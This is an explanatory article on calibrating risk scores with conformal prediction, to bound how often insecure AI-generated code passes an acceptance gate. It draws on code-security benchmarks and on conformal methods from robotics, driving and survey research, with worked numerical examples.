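# Conformal prediction for bounding the acceptance rate of unsafe AI-generated code

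## Why generated code needs an acceptance rule

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labelled cases to keep a model's error rate within a limit the user chooses in advance. It can serve as an acceptance rule for code written by a language model. A developer scores each new program for how suspicious it looks and rejects it if the score reaches a cut-off computed from programs already checked for security. If the new programs resemble the checked ones in a precise sense, the developer can state a limit on how often insecure code gets through, without knowing how the language model works or whether the scores are accurate. Little published research applies the method directly to code security, so much of the case for it comes from other uses.

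A user writes a prompt, and a generator turns it into a program. The generator may be a language model answering once, or a coding agent that reads files and runs commands before producing a solution. The user can also sample several programs for the same prompt and choose from this candidate pool. Someone or something then has to decide whether to add the code to the project. In "vibe coding", where the user describes the software and an agent writes it, that decision depends on whether the program works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes users who test the functionality but rarely inspect the code.

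### Code that works and is still open to attack

A functional test runs the program on the kind of input an honest user sends and compares the output with the expected one. It doesn't include the different inputs an attacker would send.

In one case, Wu and colleagues asked Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to rebuild a missing Java file that imports archives of YAML entries. The model read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project, and wrote its own test script with 33 checks. The class passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. It called the YAML library with default settings, which let an uploaded file name Java classes for the program to construct. Given the same task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe constructor, which behaves the same on ordinary archives, and passed both suites.

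To catch this kind of flaw, *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives every coding task in its benchmark a second set of tests, which run the program on an attack and check for consequences such as an illegal memory access, altered data or a sharp increase in running time. Each task also comes with one reference solution that passes every test and another that works but fails the security tests, which shows that the vulnerability can occur and can be avoided. As *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) points out, a failed security test proves that a vulnerability exists, but a passed test cannot rule out a flaw that it did not reach.

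The best current independent measurement of how often generated code works but is insecure comes from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), a study by a university group in Bochum. It tested 32 models from seven families on the CWEval tasks, which cover 31 entries of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 across all models. Among the newest flagship models tested, the share of single attempts that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's code worked in 94% of attempts, so roughly three in ten of its working programs were insecure. Every family had become more secure since its first release in the study, but all still produced some working code that was insecure.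 The study did not include Claude models.

These rates come from tasks chosen because they touch something security-sensitive, with prompts that never mention security, so they are weak evidence about the average line of generated code. Results are far worse on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks around 150 real vulnerabilities. The six agents they tested wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Most of the team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six and also helped write the tests and specifications, though it ranked in the middle.

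Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports that roughly 44% of generation tasks introduced a vulnerability. Veracode sells code scanning, so it has an interest in the result. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a set-up of 80 function-completion tasks in four languages, covering four weakness types, with the output checked by the company's own scanner. Averaging Veracode's figures with those from other studies would be misleading, because the tasks and the definition of "insecure" differ.

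Asking for secure code helps, but not enough. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task requesting an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities, three of the four models they reran gained between 15 and 22 percentage points, and the fourth gained about one. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, still produced working and secure code on only 46.2% of tasks. Agents are better at finding vulnerabilities than at avoiding them. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average.

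A developer who checks code after generation still needs to know how far to trust the check. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 265 real code changes, each with a known flaw, and the models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. A developer who installs one of these reviewers has no stated error rate for their own code, and conformal calibration is a way to get one.

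### The parts of the gate

The gate accepts a program only if its risk score is strictly below a threshold. A higher score means the program is more suspicious. The score could be the number of warnings from a static analyser (a tool such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit that looks for weaknesses without running the code), or a second language model's estimate of how likely the program is to contain a flaw.

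The threshold comes from a calibration set of labelled programs that were not used to build the score. "Unsafe" means only that the labelling procedure, which may be a scanner, an exploit test or a human review, marked the program as containing a security weakness. The guarantee therefore does not cover weaknesses that the procedure misses.

The score is needed because the more trustworthy labelling procedures usually can't be run on every new program, though a fast scanner can. Wu and colleagues, for example, had five security experts rewrite the test suites for their public vulnerabilities, and a new prompt arrives with no tests of that kind. The score is an easily computed substitute for such a procedure, and calibration measures how the score behaves on programs the procedure has already labelled.

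In split conformal calibration, the user chooses alpha, the highest unsafe acceptance rate they will tolerate, and then sets the threshold low enough that few of the unsafe calibration programs score below it. For a given alpha, the threshold's position depends only on the ranks of those programs' scores.

Exchangeability extends the result to a program nobody has labelled. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, so the last card is no more likely to be the highest than the first. They are not independent, since an ace on the first deal makes an ace on the second less likely. Noon temperatures in a northern city from January to July are not exchangeable, because the last reading will probably be among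 the warmest. A "hot day" threshold set on the winter readings would fail by summer. The gate requires the calibration programs and the new program to be exchangeable. A team that calibrates on small Python functions and then starts generating C for a network server is likely to violate this requirement.

The bound that follows is a marginal guarantee. It averages over draws of both the calibration set and the new case, so it doesn't hold separately for each prompt or type of weakness. An unlucky calibration set can produce a gate that accepts unsafe code at a rate above alpha. The bound also holds when the score is useless. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that a poor score can make a conformal guarantee vacuously true, which here would mean a gate that rejects nearly all code, including safe code.

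### Three rates that sound alike

"No more than 5% unsafe code accepted" can mean at least three things, which a numerical example can distinguish. In this example, alpha is 5% and the calibration set has 999 programs, of which the labelling procedure marks 399 as unsafe and 600 as safe. (The calculation also counts the new program, which turns 399 into 400 and 999 into 1,000.) The threshold accepts 19 of the unsafe programs and 300 of the safe ones.

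The false acceptance rate is the probability that the gate accepts a program, given that the program is unsafe. Here that is 19 out of 399, or 4.8%. The joint unsafe acceptance rate is the probability that a program is both unsafe and accepted, which is 19 out of all 999 programs that arrive, or 1.9%. The unsafe share of accepted code is the probability that a program is unsafe, given that the gate accepted it, which is 19 out of 319, or 6.0%.

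The same gate, on the same programs, therefore meets a 5% limit on two readings and exceeds it on the third. These are counts on the calibration programs, and a guarantee about the next program requires a further step. The unsafe share matters most after deployment, since a team ships only accepted code. It is also the hardest of the three to control, because it depends on how much safe code gets through and how often the generator writes unsafe code. The false acceptance rate doesn't depend on how often the generator writes unsafe code, as long as the kind of unsafe code stays the same, which is very useful because the benchmark figures vary widely.

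### From prediction sets to programs

Conformal prediction originally produced prediction sets, not accept-or-reject gates. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trace it to papers by Gammerman, Vovk, Saunders and colleagues in 1998 and 1999, and the split version to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. If a picture could show either a wolf or a husky, the classifier returns both labels, and calibration makes the set large enough to contain the right label with a chosen probability. The split version keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for each new prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues later generalised the idea to conformal risk control, which bounds the expected value of any loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold increases. *Conf-Gen* extends that to generative models and weakens the one-direction requirement.

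Programs are difficult to use as labels in a prediction set because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, and a set of them would be too large to read. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) addresses this with partial programs. The method replaces parts of the generated program with holes, and the prediction set is every program that can be made by filling them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with high confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the prediction set contains the true program for at least a chosen fraction of prompts.

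Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, object that a programming task rarely has only one correct program. They sample extra solutions for each calibration task, use test cases to find the correct ones, and count the prediction set as a success if it contains any correct solution. They also drop the older method's requirement that the sets shrink steadily as the threshold rises. When producing partial programs, their method removed up to 24.5% less code than the best competitor at the same level of risk, in tests on three open models and three Python benchmarks. Even so, in one run with the risk level at 10% and up to 5% error allowed in the calibration labels, it removed 71.8% of the nodes in the program's syntax tree.

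These results give a finite-sample guarantee for generated code, but they don't solve the acceptance problem because they bound a different event. A prediction set succeeds when it contains a correct program, even if it also contains incorrect ones, so enlarging the set makes success easier. A gate puts one particular program into use and fails if that program is unsafe. Its failure rate falls as it accepts less, reaching zero when it accepts nothing. Xu and colleagues also judge correctness only by running test cases, which Kimi-K3's importer passed. If there is a hole where that importer calls the YAML library, the resulting set contains both the version with the safe constructor and the version with the default one. The guarantee holds for this set, but it doesn't determine which version to use.

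## The case for calibrating any risk score

A gate that decides about one program at a time needs only the risk scores of programs that the labelling procedure has already marked as unsafe, and the score of the new program. It does not use the generator's weights or token probabilities, so it works for a model that a team can reach only through a company's API. The team does not have to assume that the scores follow any particular distribution, or first show that the score finds vulnerabilities.

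The limit on the false acceptance rate is proved for any kind of output, including programs. The experiments test the mathematics in robotics, medical imaging and opinion surveys, so they don't show how good the available risk scores for code are.

### A threshold from ranks

Let n be the number of unsafe programs in the calibration set. The team sorts their scores from lowest to highest, multiplies alpha by n + 1, and rounds down to a whole number k. The gate accepts a new program only if its score is below the k-th lowest unsafe score. With the 399 unsafe programs from the earlier example and an alpha of 5%, k is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the threshold is the 20th lowest score, and 19 of the unsafe calibration programs score below it.

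To see why this works, suppose the next program is also unsafe and no two scores are equal. Under exchangeability, the order in which the programs arrived carries no information about their scores, so when the new score is sorted with the other 399, it is equally likely to be in any of the 400 places. The gate accepts the program if fewer than 20 calibration scores are below its own, which means its score is among the lowest 20. The probability of that is 20/400, or 5%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which cannot exceed alpha because k is rounded down.

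*A level is not a rank* (Lalakiya, 2026) explains the extra 1 by counting the gaps around sorted scores. There are 400 gaps around 399 scores, including the two open ends, and a new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. The gate accepts a score that falls into one of the lowest 20.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten or taking logarithms changes nothing. It also doesn't use the safe programs. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied warning systems for robots and drivers, where a missed warning corresponds to an accepted unsafe program. When they removed safe examples from their calibration data, so that dangerous ones made up a larger share, the results did not change in any important way. A team calibrating a code gate can likewise fill its calibration set with unsafe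 programs, provided they are the kind of unsafe program the generator will write.

### How many unsafe programs it takes

If alpha × (n + 1) is less than 1, k is 0, so there is no k-th lowest score and the gate has to reject everything. Avoiding this requires at least 1/alpha − 1 unsafe programs, which is 19 for an alpha of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

On the CWEval tasks, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts worked but failed the security test. At that rate, a team could easily find 19 such programs, because it would need only about 150 attempts. Finding the 999 needed for a limit of one in a thousand would take about 7,700 attempts, and however good the risk score is, somebody would have to label each one with a procedure the team trusts. Ordinary prompts would probably require even more attempts, because the CWEval tasks are security-sensitive by design.

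A better rule would not remove the requirement. Luo and colleagues proved that any rule relying only on the order of the scores must reject at least 1 − (n + 1) × alpha of the safe cases for its guarantee to hold. With 50 unsafe examples and an alpha of 0.1%, it must reject at least 94.9% of safe programs, even if the score separates safe from unsafe perfectly. A rule can accept the remaining 5.1% only if it sometimes accepts programs at random. Luo and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the same limit holds for rules that also use the values of the scores.

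With 19 unsafe programs, the minimum, k is 1, so the gate accepts only programs that look less suspicious than every unsafe program in the calibration set. A single vulnerable program that happens to look safe can therefore set the threshold. Adding examples does not help until the 39th, when k rises to 2. With 38 examples, the average false acceptance rate is 1/39, or 2.6%, about half of what the team said it would tolerate. The efficient calibration set sizes are those where alpha × (n + 1) is a whole number.

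### A valid bound from a useless score

Luo and colleagues first tested their warning systems on recorded driving. Software called Trajectron++ predicted where the surrounding cars would go, and they used the predicted distance to the nearest car as the score. On nuScenes, which has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, they had only 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. The share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed within the bound, and unnecessary warnings were well under 1%.

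Luo and colleagues' second system predicted whether a robot arm would fail to pick up an object, using a neural network's estimate of success as the score. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the good grasps. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. They then deliberately degraded the score by making it a quarter random noise, then half, then all noise. The miss rate stayed within its limit every time, but false alarms rose at each step, reaching 90% to 95% of the good grasps with pure noise.

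A random score gives safe and unsafe programs the same chance of falling below the threshold, so with an alpha of 5% the gate accepts 5% of each. In the running example, it would accept about 30 of the 600 safe programs, compared with 300 for the score assumed there.

Even random scores can satisfy the guarantee, so it is no evidence that the scanner works. But calibration does change how a bad scanner fails. An uncalibrated weak score lets vulnerabilities through, and the team may learn of them only after an attack. If the score is calibrated, the gate rejects a lot of safe code instead, and the team can measure how much before deployment by running the gate on the safe samples in its own labelled data.

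Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested essentially the same gate on a robot arm. The arm tips an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and a learned model predicts the probability of a spill. One version of the model uses only camera images, and another also uses readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only version was overconfident and gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused spills. A developer who trusted those probabilities and blocked only movements rated at 20% or higher would have let most spills happen.

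Kim and colleagues calibrated on 50 spills with an alpha of 12%, so k was 6. The gate executed a movement only if its predicted spill probability was strictly below the threshold, which was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both versions allowed 7 pours, or 14%. That is slightly above the target, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. With an empty bottle, where pouring does no harm, the version with touch poured 60% of the time and the camera-only version 18%, so adding touch made the robot much more useful at the same measured error rate on dangerous cases.

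Opinion research gives a similar result. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted how Americans would answer a five-option question about the impact of AI, aiming for prediction sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time. A baseline that used only how common each answer was, and none of the 66 facts known about each respondent, reached 91.0%. Its sets averaged 3.74 answers, compared with 3.24 for their best model.

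### Tied scores

The rank proof assumed that no two scores are equal, but scanner scores often tie because they are small whole numbers and many programs get a zero.

Suppose that 120 of the 399 unsafe programs produce no warnings. The threshold, which is the 20th lowest score, is then 0. No program can have fewer than zero warnings, so a gate that accepts only scores strictly below the threshold rejects everything. The guarantee still holds, because ties can only reduce what a strict comparison accepts, but the gate is useless. If a programmer writes `<=` instead of `<`, the gate accepts every program without warnings, including 30% of the unsafe ones, which is six times the limit.

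The usual fix is to break ties at random. Luo and colleagues do this in their algorithm, and Rafe and Das build it into their score. Each program gets a random number between 0 and 1, which ranks it among programs with the same count. In the example, the gate would then accept about one in six of the programs without warnings, and the false acceptance rate would return to exactly 5%. But the gate would also reject about five in six of the safe programs without warnings, and two identical programs could get different verdicts. A user who resubmits a rejected program may get a new random number, which is one of the ways repeated attempts weaken the bound.

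An informative tie-breaker is better. The team could ask a language model to rate the programs the scanner doesn't flag, and order them by that rating. The proof holds for any score, including the combined one, so nobody has to show that the ratings are accurate, though the gate accepts more safe code if they are.

### Why the score has to stay fixed

The rank argument also requires that the same rule score old and new programs, and that rule must not have been trained on the calibration set. Suppose a classifier memorised the 399 unsafe programs during training and gives each a score close to 0.99, so that the threshold is also close to 0.99. A new unsafe program that was not in the training data might score 0.6, and the gate would accept it. The new program is no longer equally likely to take any place in the list, because training has pushed the other 399 to the top.

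For this reason Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, keep their calibration data out of training and state their guarantee as conditional on the training data, so the score is a fixed function by the time calibration begins. Luo and colleagues likewise calibrated on the validation scenes of nuScenes, because Trajectron++ had been trained on the training scenes.

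The scoring rule must also stay fixed after calibration. New Semgrep rules, a reworded prompt for the reviewing model, or a provider's silent replacement of that model each produce a different score, for which the old threshold is not valid. The team can still reuse the labels, which are the expensive part, by running the new version on the old calibration programs and sorting again, as long as nobody used those programs to develop the new version. Trying five scores on the calibration set and keeping the one that accepts the most safe code is a milder form of developing a score on the calibration programs. Choosing the score on a separate batch of labelled programs avoids this problem.

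### Limiting unsafe code in everything the generator writes

A team may care less about the share of unsafe programs that the gate accepts than about the joint unsafe acceptance rate, which is the share of all programs that are both unsafe and accepted. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for bounding this rate. The rule assigns each case a loss, a number that measures how bad the outcome was, and sets the threshold so that the expected loss on the next case is at most alpha. For the gate, the loss is 1 if a program is unsafe and accepted and 0 otherwise.

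Now let n count all the calibration programs, safe and unsafe. The team picks the largest threshold at which

(accepted unsafe programs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

With 999 programs and an alpha of 5%, at most 49 unsafe programs can be accepted, because (49 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 5%. The threshold is therefore the 50th lowest unsafe score.

The proof compares this threshold with the one the team would choose if it already knew the next program's score and label. That would be the largest threshold at which at most 5% of all 1,000 programs were both unsafe and accepted. It doesn't depend on which of the 1,000 programs is the new one, so by exchangeability the new program is equally likely to be any of them, and its chance of being both unsafe and accepted is at most 5%. The real rule adds 1 to the count, which amounts to assuming that the next program is unsafe and accepted, so its threshold is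 never higher than the hypothetical one. Lowering a threshold never turns a rejected program into an accepted one, so under the real rule the chance that the next program is both unsafe and accepted is also at most 5%.

The limit is also tight. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least alpha − 2/(n + 1), or 4.8% in the example, if the cases are independent and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any particular threshold. In one experiment, they set a 10% limit on the fraction of polyp pixels that a segmentation model misses in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the model missed an average of 9.87%. With 4,000 calibration images from a collection of everyday photographs, where the loss was the fraction of objects missed, the average was 9.96%.

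Applied to the 399 unsafe programs alone, the formula becomes (accepted unsafe programs + 1)/400 ≤ 5%. This allows 19 accepted unsafe programs and gives the same false-acceptance threshold as before. The rank rule is therefore a special case of conformal risk control, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the equivalence for split conformal prediction in general.

The same alpha makes the gate far more permissive in the joint version. The gate now accepts 49 of the 399 unsafe calibration programs, up from 19, and the next unsafe program has a 50/400, or 12.5%, chance of passing. This still satisfies the rule because only about 40% of the programs are unsafe, and 12.5% of 40% is 5%. If unsafe programs were rarer, the gate would be more permissive still. With only 40 unsafe programs among the 999, a gate that accepts every program would satisfy the rule, since 41/1,000 is 4.1%.

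The joint rate also changes with the generator. If unsafe programs rose from 40% to 60% of the output and were otherwise unchanged, the gate's false acceptance rate would stay at 12.5%, but the joint rate would rise from 5% to 7.5%. A team that expects to change models or prompts is better off with the false-acceptance threshold. The joint threshold has a practical advantage because its minimum of 19, 99 or 999 counts both safe and unsafe programs, so the team doesn't have to find that many unsafe ones.

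The bound may not hold if the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such a loss for which the rule fails almost as badly as possible. The unsafe share of accepted code can also rise or fall as the threshold increases, so bounding it requires a different method.

### What one calibration set delivers

Both bounds are marginal guarantees, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes for conformal risk control. But a team normally calibrates once, which fixes the threshold and therefore the gate's long-run false acceptance rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that calibrating again on fresh data would give a different rate, even if both rates were measured on infinitely many cases.

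How far the rate is likely to stray can be calculated exactly if the unsafe programs are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Each unsafe program has a percentile, which is the fraction of all the unsafe programs the generator might write that score lower. If there are no ties, the percentile of a randomly drawn unsafe program is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gate's long-run false acceptance rate is the percentile of the program that sets the threshold, so it is the k-th lowest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 and follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives this proof for prediction sets, and *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to a 2012 paper by Vovk.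 The distribution depends only on k and n, so it is again the same for an excellent score and a random one.

In the example, this distribution is Beta(20, 380), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten would produce a gate with a rate between roughly 3.3% and 6.9%. A team that calibrates once on 399 unsafe programs has a 47% chance of getting a gate that exceeds its stated 5% limit, usually by a small amount. The standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) observes, while the tail gives the probability of an unfavourable calibration set.

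The spread is much wider with small calibration sets. With the minimum of 19 unsafe programs, the distribution is Beta(1, 19), with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the gate has a 13.5% chance of accepting more than one unsafe program in ten. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compared calibration sets of 1,000 and 100 on synthetic data and concluded that at 100 the spread was already too wide for the average to be a good guide to what a user would get. The *Gentle Introduction* considers 1,000 sufficient for most purposes. For a false-acceptance gate, that means 1,000 unsafe programs, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.7 points at an alpha of 5%.

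A team that wants a guarantee about its own gate can lower k. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this to the statistician Samuel Wilks's much older tolerance regions, which contain a chosen share of a population with a chosen confidence. The gate's rate exceeds 5% when fewer than k of the 399 calibration programs come from the lowest-scoring 5% of all unsafe programs. That count follows a binomial distribution, so the probability can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The rate stays within 5% for 93.7% of calibration sets when k is 14 and for 96.4% when k is 13, so 13 is the largest k that gives 95% confidence. The gate then accepts 12 of the 399 unsafe calibration programs, and its average false acceptance rate falls to 3.25%.

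Setting k to 1 in the same calculation gives the smallest calibration set that allows any guarantee at 95% confidence. This set is about three times the size needed for a guarantee that holds on average.

| Alpha | Unsafe programs needed, on average | Unsafe programs needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These figures weaken one argument for the average guarantee. Luo and colleagues claim that their method needs far less data than methods that give a stated confidence, with the number of examples proportional to 1/alpha rather than 1/alpha². They get the squared figure from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that would require about 600 unsafe examples where the table has 59. With the exact distribution, the stronger guarantee needs three times as many examples as the average one at every alpha in the table. Collecting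 the extra examples seems sensible for a gate that a team will calibrate once and then rely on for months.

Luo and colleagues also point out that failures can cluster. Their guarantee covers each case separately, which suits a driver who will face very few dangerous moments. It may reassure a company with a large fleet much less, because many warnings could fail together. Failures did not cluster in their driving data. With the limit at 6%, the miss rate had a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points across random splits, no more than chance alone would produce with around 50 dangerous examples.

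Clusters are more of a concern in generated code because a single model writes all of it and repeats the same patterns, such as Kimi-K3's use of the YAML library's default settings. If a scanner misses an insecure pattern in one file, it will probably miss it in the next hundred. A company that accepts thousands of programs from one model should therefore expect failures in batches that share the same flaw.

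### Off-by-one errors in released software

A team will probably take the threshold from a library, and the library may return the wrong one. Lalakiya, an independent researcher, audited ten Python packages that compute conformal thresholds, checking 39 places in their code where a requested level is converted to a position in the sorted list. All seven implementations for ordinary tabular data used the correct rank, but he found errors in forecasting libraries. One of them, darts, uses a rank one too low at some calibration set sizes. At a requested coverage of 90%, the share of its intervals containing the true value was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points lower than with the correct rank at the three affected sizes he tested. It was identical at the three unaffected sizes, so a test using only those would have missed the error.

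The largest shortfall at that level had a simpler cause, too little calibration data. Another forecasting library, statsforecast, calibrates on two cases by default, but a 90% interval needs at least nine. It still returned an interval, which contained the true value 58.4% of the time on the first archive of time series Lalakiya used. Across the packages, he found 14 ways to request a threshold from too few cases, and 5 of them returned a finite number without an error or a warning. He reported the defects to the maintainers, who had merged 6 of his 19 fixes by mid-November 2026. The forecasting libraries' documentation describes an ordinary quantile of past errors and doesn't claim the conformal guarantee, so some of these gaps reflect misleading names more than failures to meet a documented guarantee.

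None of the ten packages is a gate for code, but the same mistake is easy to make when building one. The obvious way to set the threshold is to compute the 5% quantile of the unsafe scores with numpy, the standard numerical library for Python, which by default interpolates between neighbouring scores. With 399 unsafe programs, the result lies between the 20th and 21st lowest scores, so the false acceptance rate is between 5% and 5.25%, which hardly matters. With 19, the result lies between the lowest and second lowest scores, and the rate can reach 10%, twice the limit. With 10, too few for any valid threshold at 5%, numpy still returns a number, and a gate that uses it accepts between 9% and 18% of unsafe code on average.

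Lalakiya finds that, for a single user, such errors are usually smaller than the random variation between calibration samples. The one-rank error was under one standard deviation in 21 of the 24 feasible combinations of level and sample size that he worked out. Over many calibrations, however, the random variation averages out and the rank error remains, so an organisation that recalibrates a gate for every project will systematically exceed its limit. Sorting the unsafe scores and taking the k-th one directly, instead of calling a quantile function, avoids the error. If k is 0, the gate must reject everything.

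## The case for bounding the unsafe share of accepted code

The argument for limiting the unsafe share of accepted code is that a team ships only the code its gate accepts. Setting a threshold for that share requires a different calculation from setting one for the false acceptance rate. Two studies from 2026 apply such calculations to generated code, but both address functional errors, not vulnerabilities.

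### What a 5% false acceptance rate leaves open

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 are unsafe, and the gate accepts 5% of the unsafe ones, or 20. The unsafe share of accepted code depends on how many of the 600 safe programs the gate accepts. If it accepts 90% of them, the team receives 560 programs, and 3.6% are unsafe. If it accepts 30%, the team receives 200, and 10% are unsafe. If it accepts 5%, the team receives 50, and 40% are unsafe.

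Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

unsafe share = (u × f) / (u × f + (1 − u) × s)

Here u is the fraction of programs that are unsafe, f is the false acceptance rate, and s is the fraction of safe programs that the gate accepts. A random score produces the 40% case, in which the accepted code has the same unsafe share as the generator's unfiltered output.

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, rearrange the formula to show how well a score must separate safe cases from unsafe ones. To keep the unsafe share at or below a limit alpha, the gate must accept safe programs at least

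u × (1 − alpha) / ((1 − u) × alpha)

times as often as unsafe ones. With 40% of programs unsafe and a limit of 5%, the ratio is 12.7, so a gate that accepts 5% of unsafe code has to accept at least 63% of safe code. If 13% of programs are unsafe, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on the CWEval tasks, the ratio is only 2.8. On the harder tasks of Wu and colleagues, roughly three in four working programs were insecure, which raises the ratio to 57. A gate that accepted all the safe code there could accept no more than 1.75% of the unsafe code.

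A team can estimate this ratio from a small labelled sample before building anything. If the score is far from it at every threshold, no calibration method will produce a useful gate.

### Why the share can rise or fall with the threshold

Raising the threshold never reduces the number of unsafe programs accepted, but it can raise or lower their share of all accepted programs. Suppose a scanner misses one insecure pattern completely, so programs with that pattern get very low risk scores. Among the 100 lowest-scoring programs, 10 are unsafe, or 10%. Raising the threshold to accept the next 400 programs adds 10 unsafe ones, and the share falls to 4% (20 of 500). Raising it again to accept another 200 adds 100 unsafe ones, and the share rises to 17% (120 of 700). The unsafe share is therefore within a 5% limit at the middle threshold, but not at the lower or higher one.

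Conformal risk control can't be used to bound the unsafe share of accepted code, because it needs every program's loss to move in the same direction as the acceptance threshold rises. A team could write a 5% limit as an average loss by counting each accepted unsafe program as +0.95, each accepted safe program as −0.05, and each rejected program as 0. The average is zero or less exactly when the unsafe share is at most 5%. But raising the threshold to accept more programs increases the loss on unsafe programs and reduces it on safe ones.

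Very strict thresholds also make the observed unsafe share an unreliable estimate, because the gate accepts so few programs. If it accepts only three calibration programs, the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The calculation therefore has to account for the number of accepted calibration programs.

### Testing a fixed list of thresholds

Learn Then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general procedure, which would work as follows for a code gate.

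The team first lists candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration labels. For example, it could choose the scores below which 10%, 20% or 30% of unlabelled programs fall. It then runs the gate on the calibration set at each threshold and counts the accepted programs and how many of them are unsafe.

Next it computes an upper bound on the true unsafe share at each threshold. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with the count. If the gate accepted 300 programs and none were unsafe, the bound at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, or 0.99%. If the true share were higher, the chance of 300 safe programs in a row would be below 5%. This calculation again assumes independent draws, not just exchangeability.

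The bound grows quickly when unsafe programs turn up among the accepted ones. These are the numbers of accepted programs a team needs to certify a limit with 95% confidence at a single threshold:

| Unsafe programs among those accepted | Accepted programs needed for a 5% limit | Accepted programs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

In the running example, 19 of the 319 accepted programs were unsafe, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 8.6% on the unsafe share. Certifying a 5% limit would have required at most 9 unsafe programs among the 319, or 2.8%.

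The team then has to correct for testing several thresholds, because each test can pass by luck. If the unsafe share exceeded the limit at all 20 thresholds, and each test independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The tests share calibration data, so the real chance is usually lower, but it is hard to calculate. The Bonferroni correction avoids this calculation by dividing the permitted error probability, delta, by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds and a delta of 5%, each test is allowed a 0.5% error probability, and the bound for 300 accepted programs with none unsafe rises from 0.99% to 1.75%. Certifying a 1% limit then takes 528 accepted programs with none unsafe, instead of 299.

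Finally, the team keeps the threshold that accepts the most code among those whose bounds are within the limit. With confidence of at least 1 − delta, the gate the team will use then keeps the unsafe share of the code it accepts within the limit. If no threshold passes, the gate rejects everything.

### The order of the search

Testing thresholds in a fixed order can avoid the Bonferroni correction. The team starts with the strictest threshold, uses the full delta for each test, and stops at the first failure, keeping the last threshold that passed. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has probability at most delta. The strictest threshold must accept enough programs for its bound to be useful. If it accepts only 30, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe share is 9.5% even when all 30 are safe, so a search for a 5% limit would stop at the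 first test.

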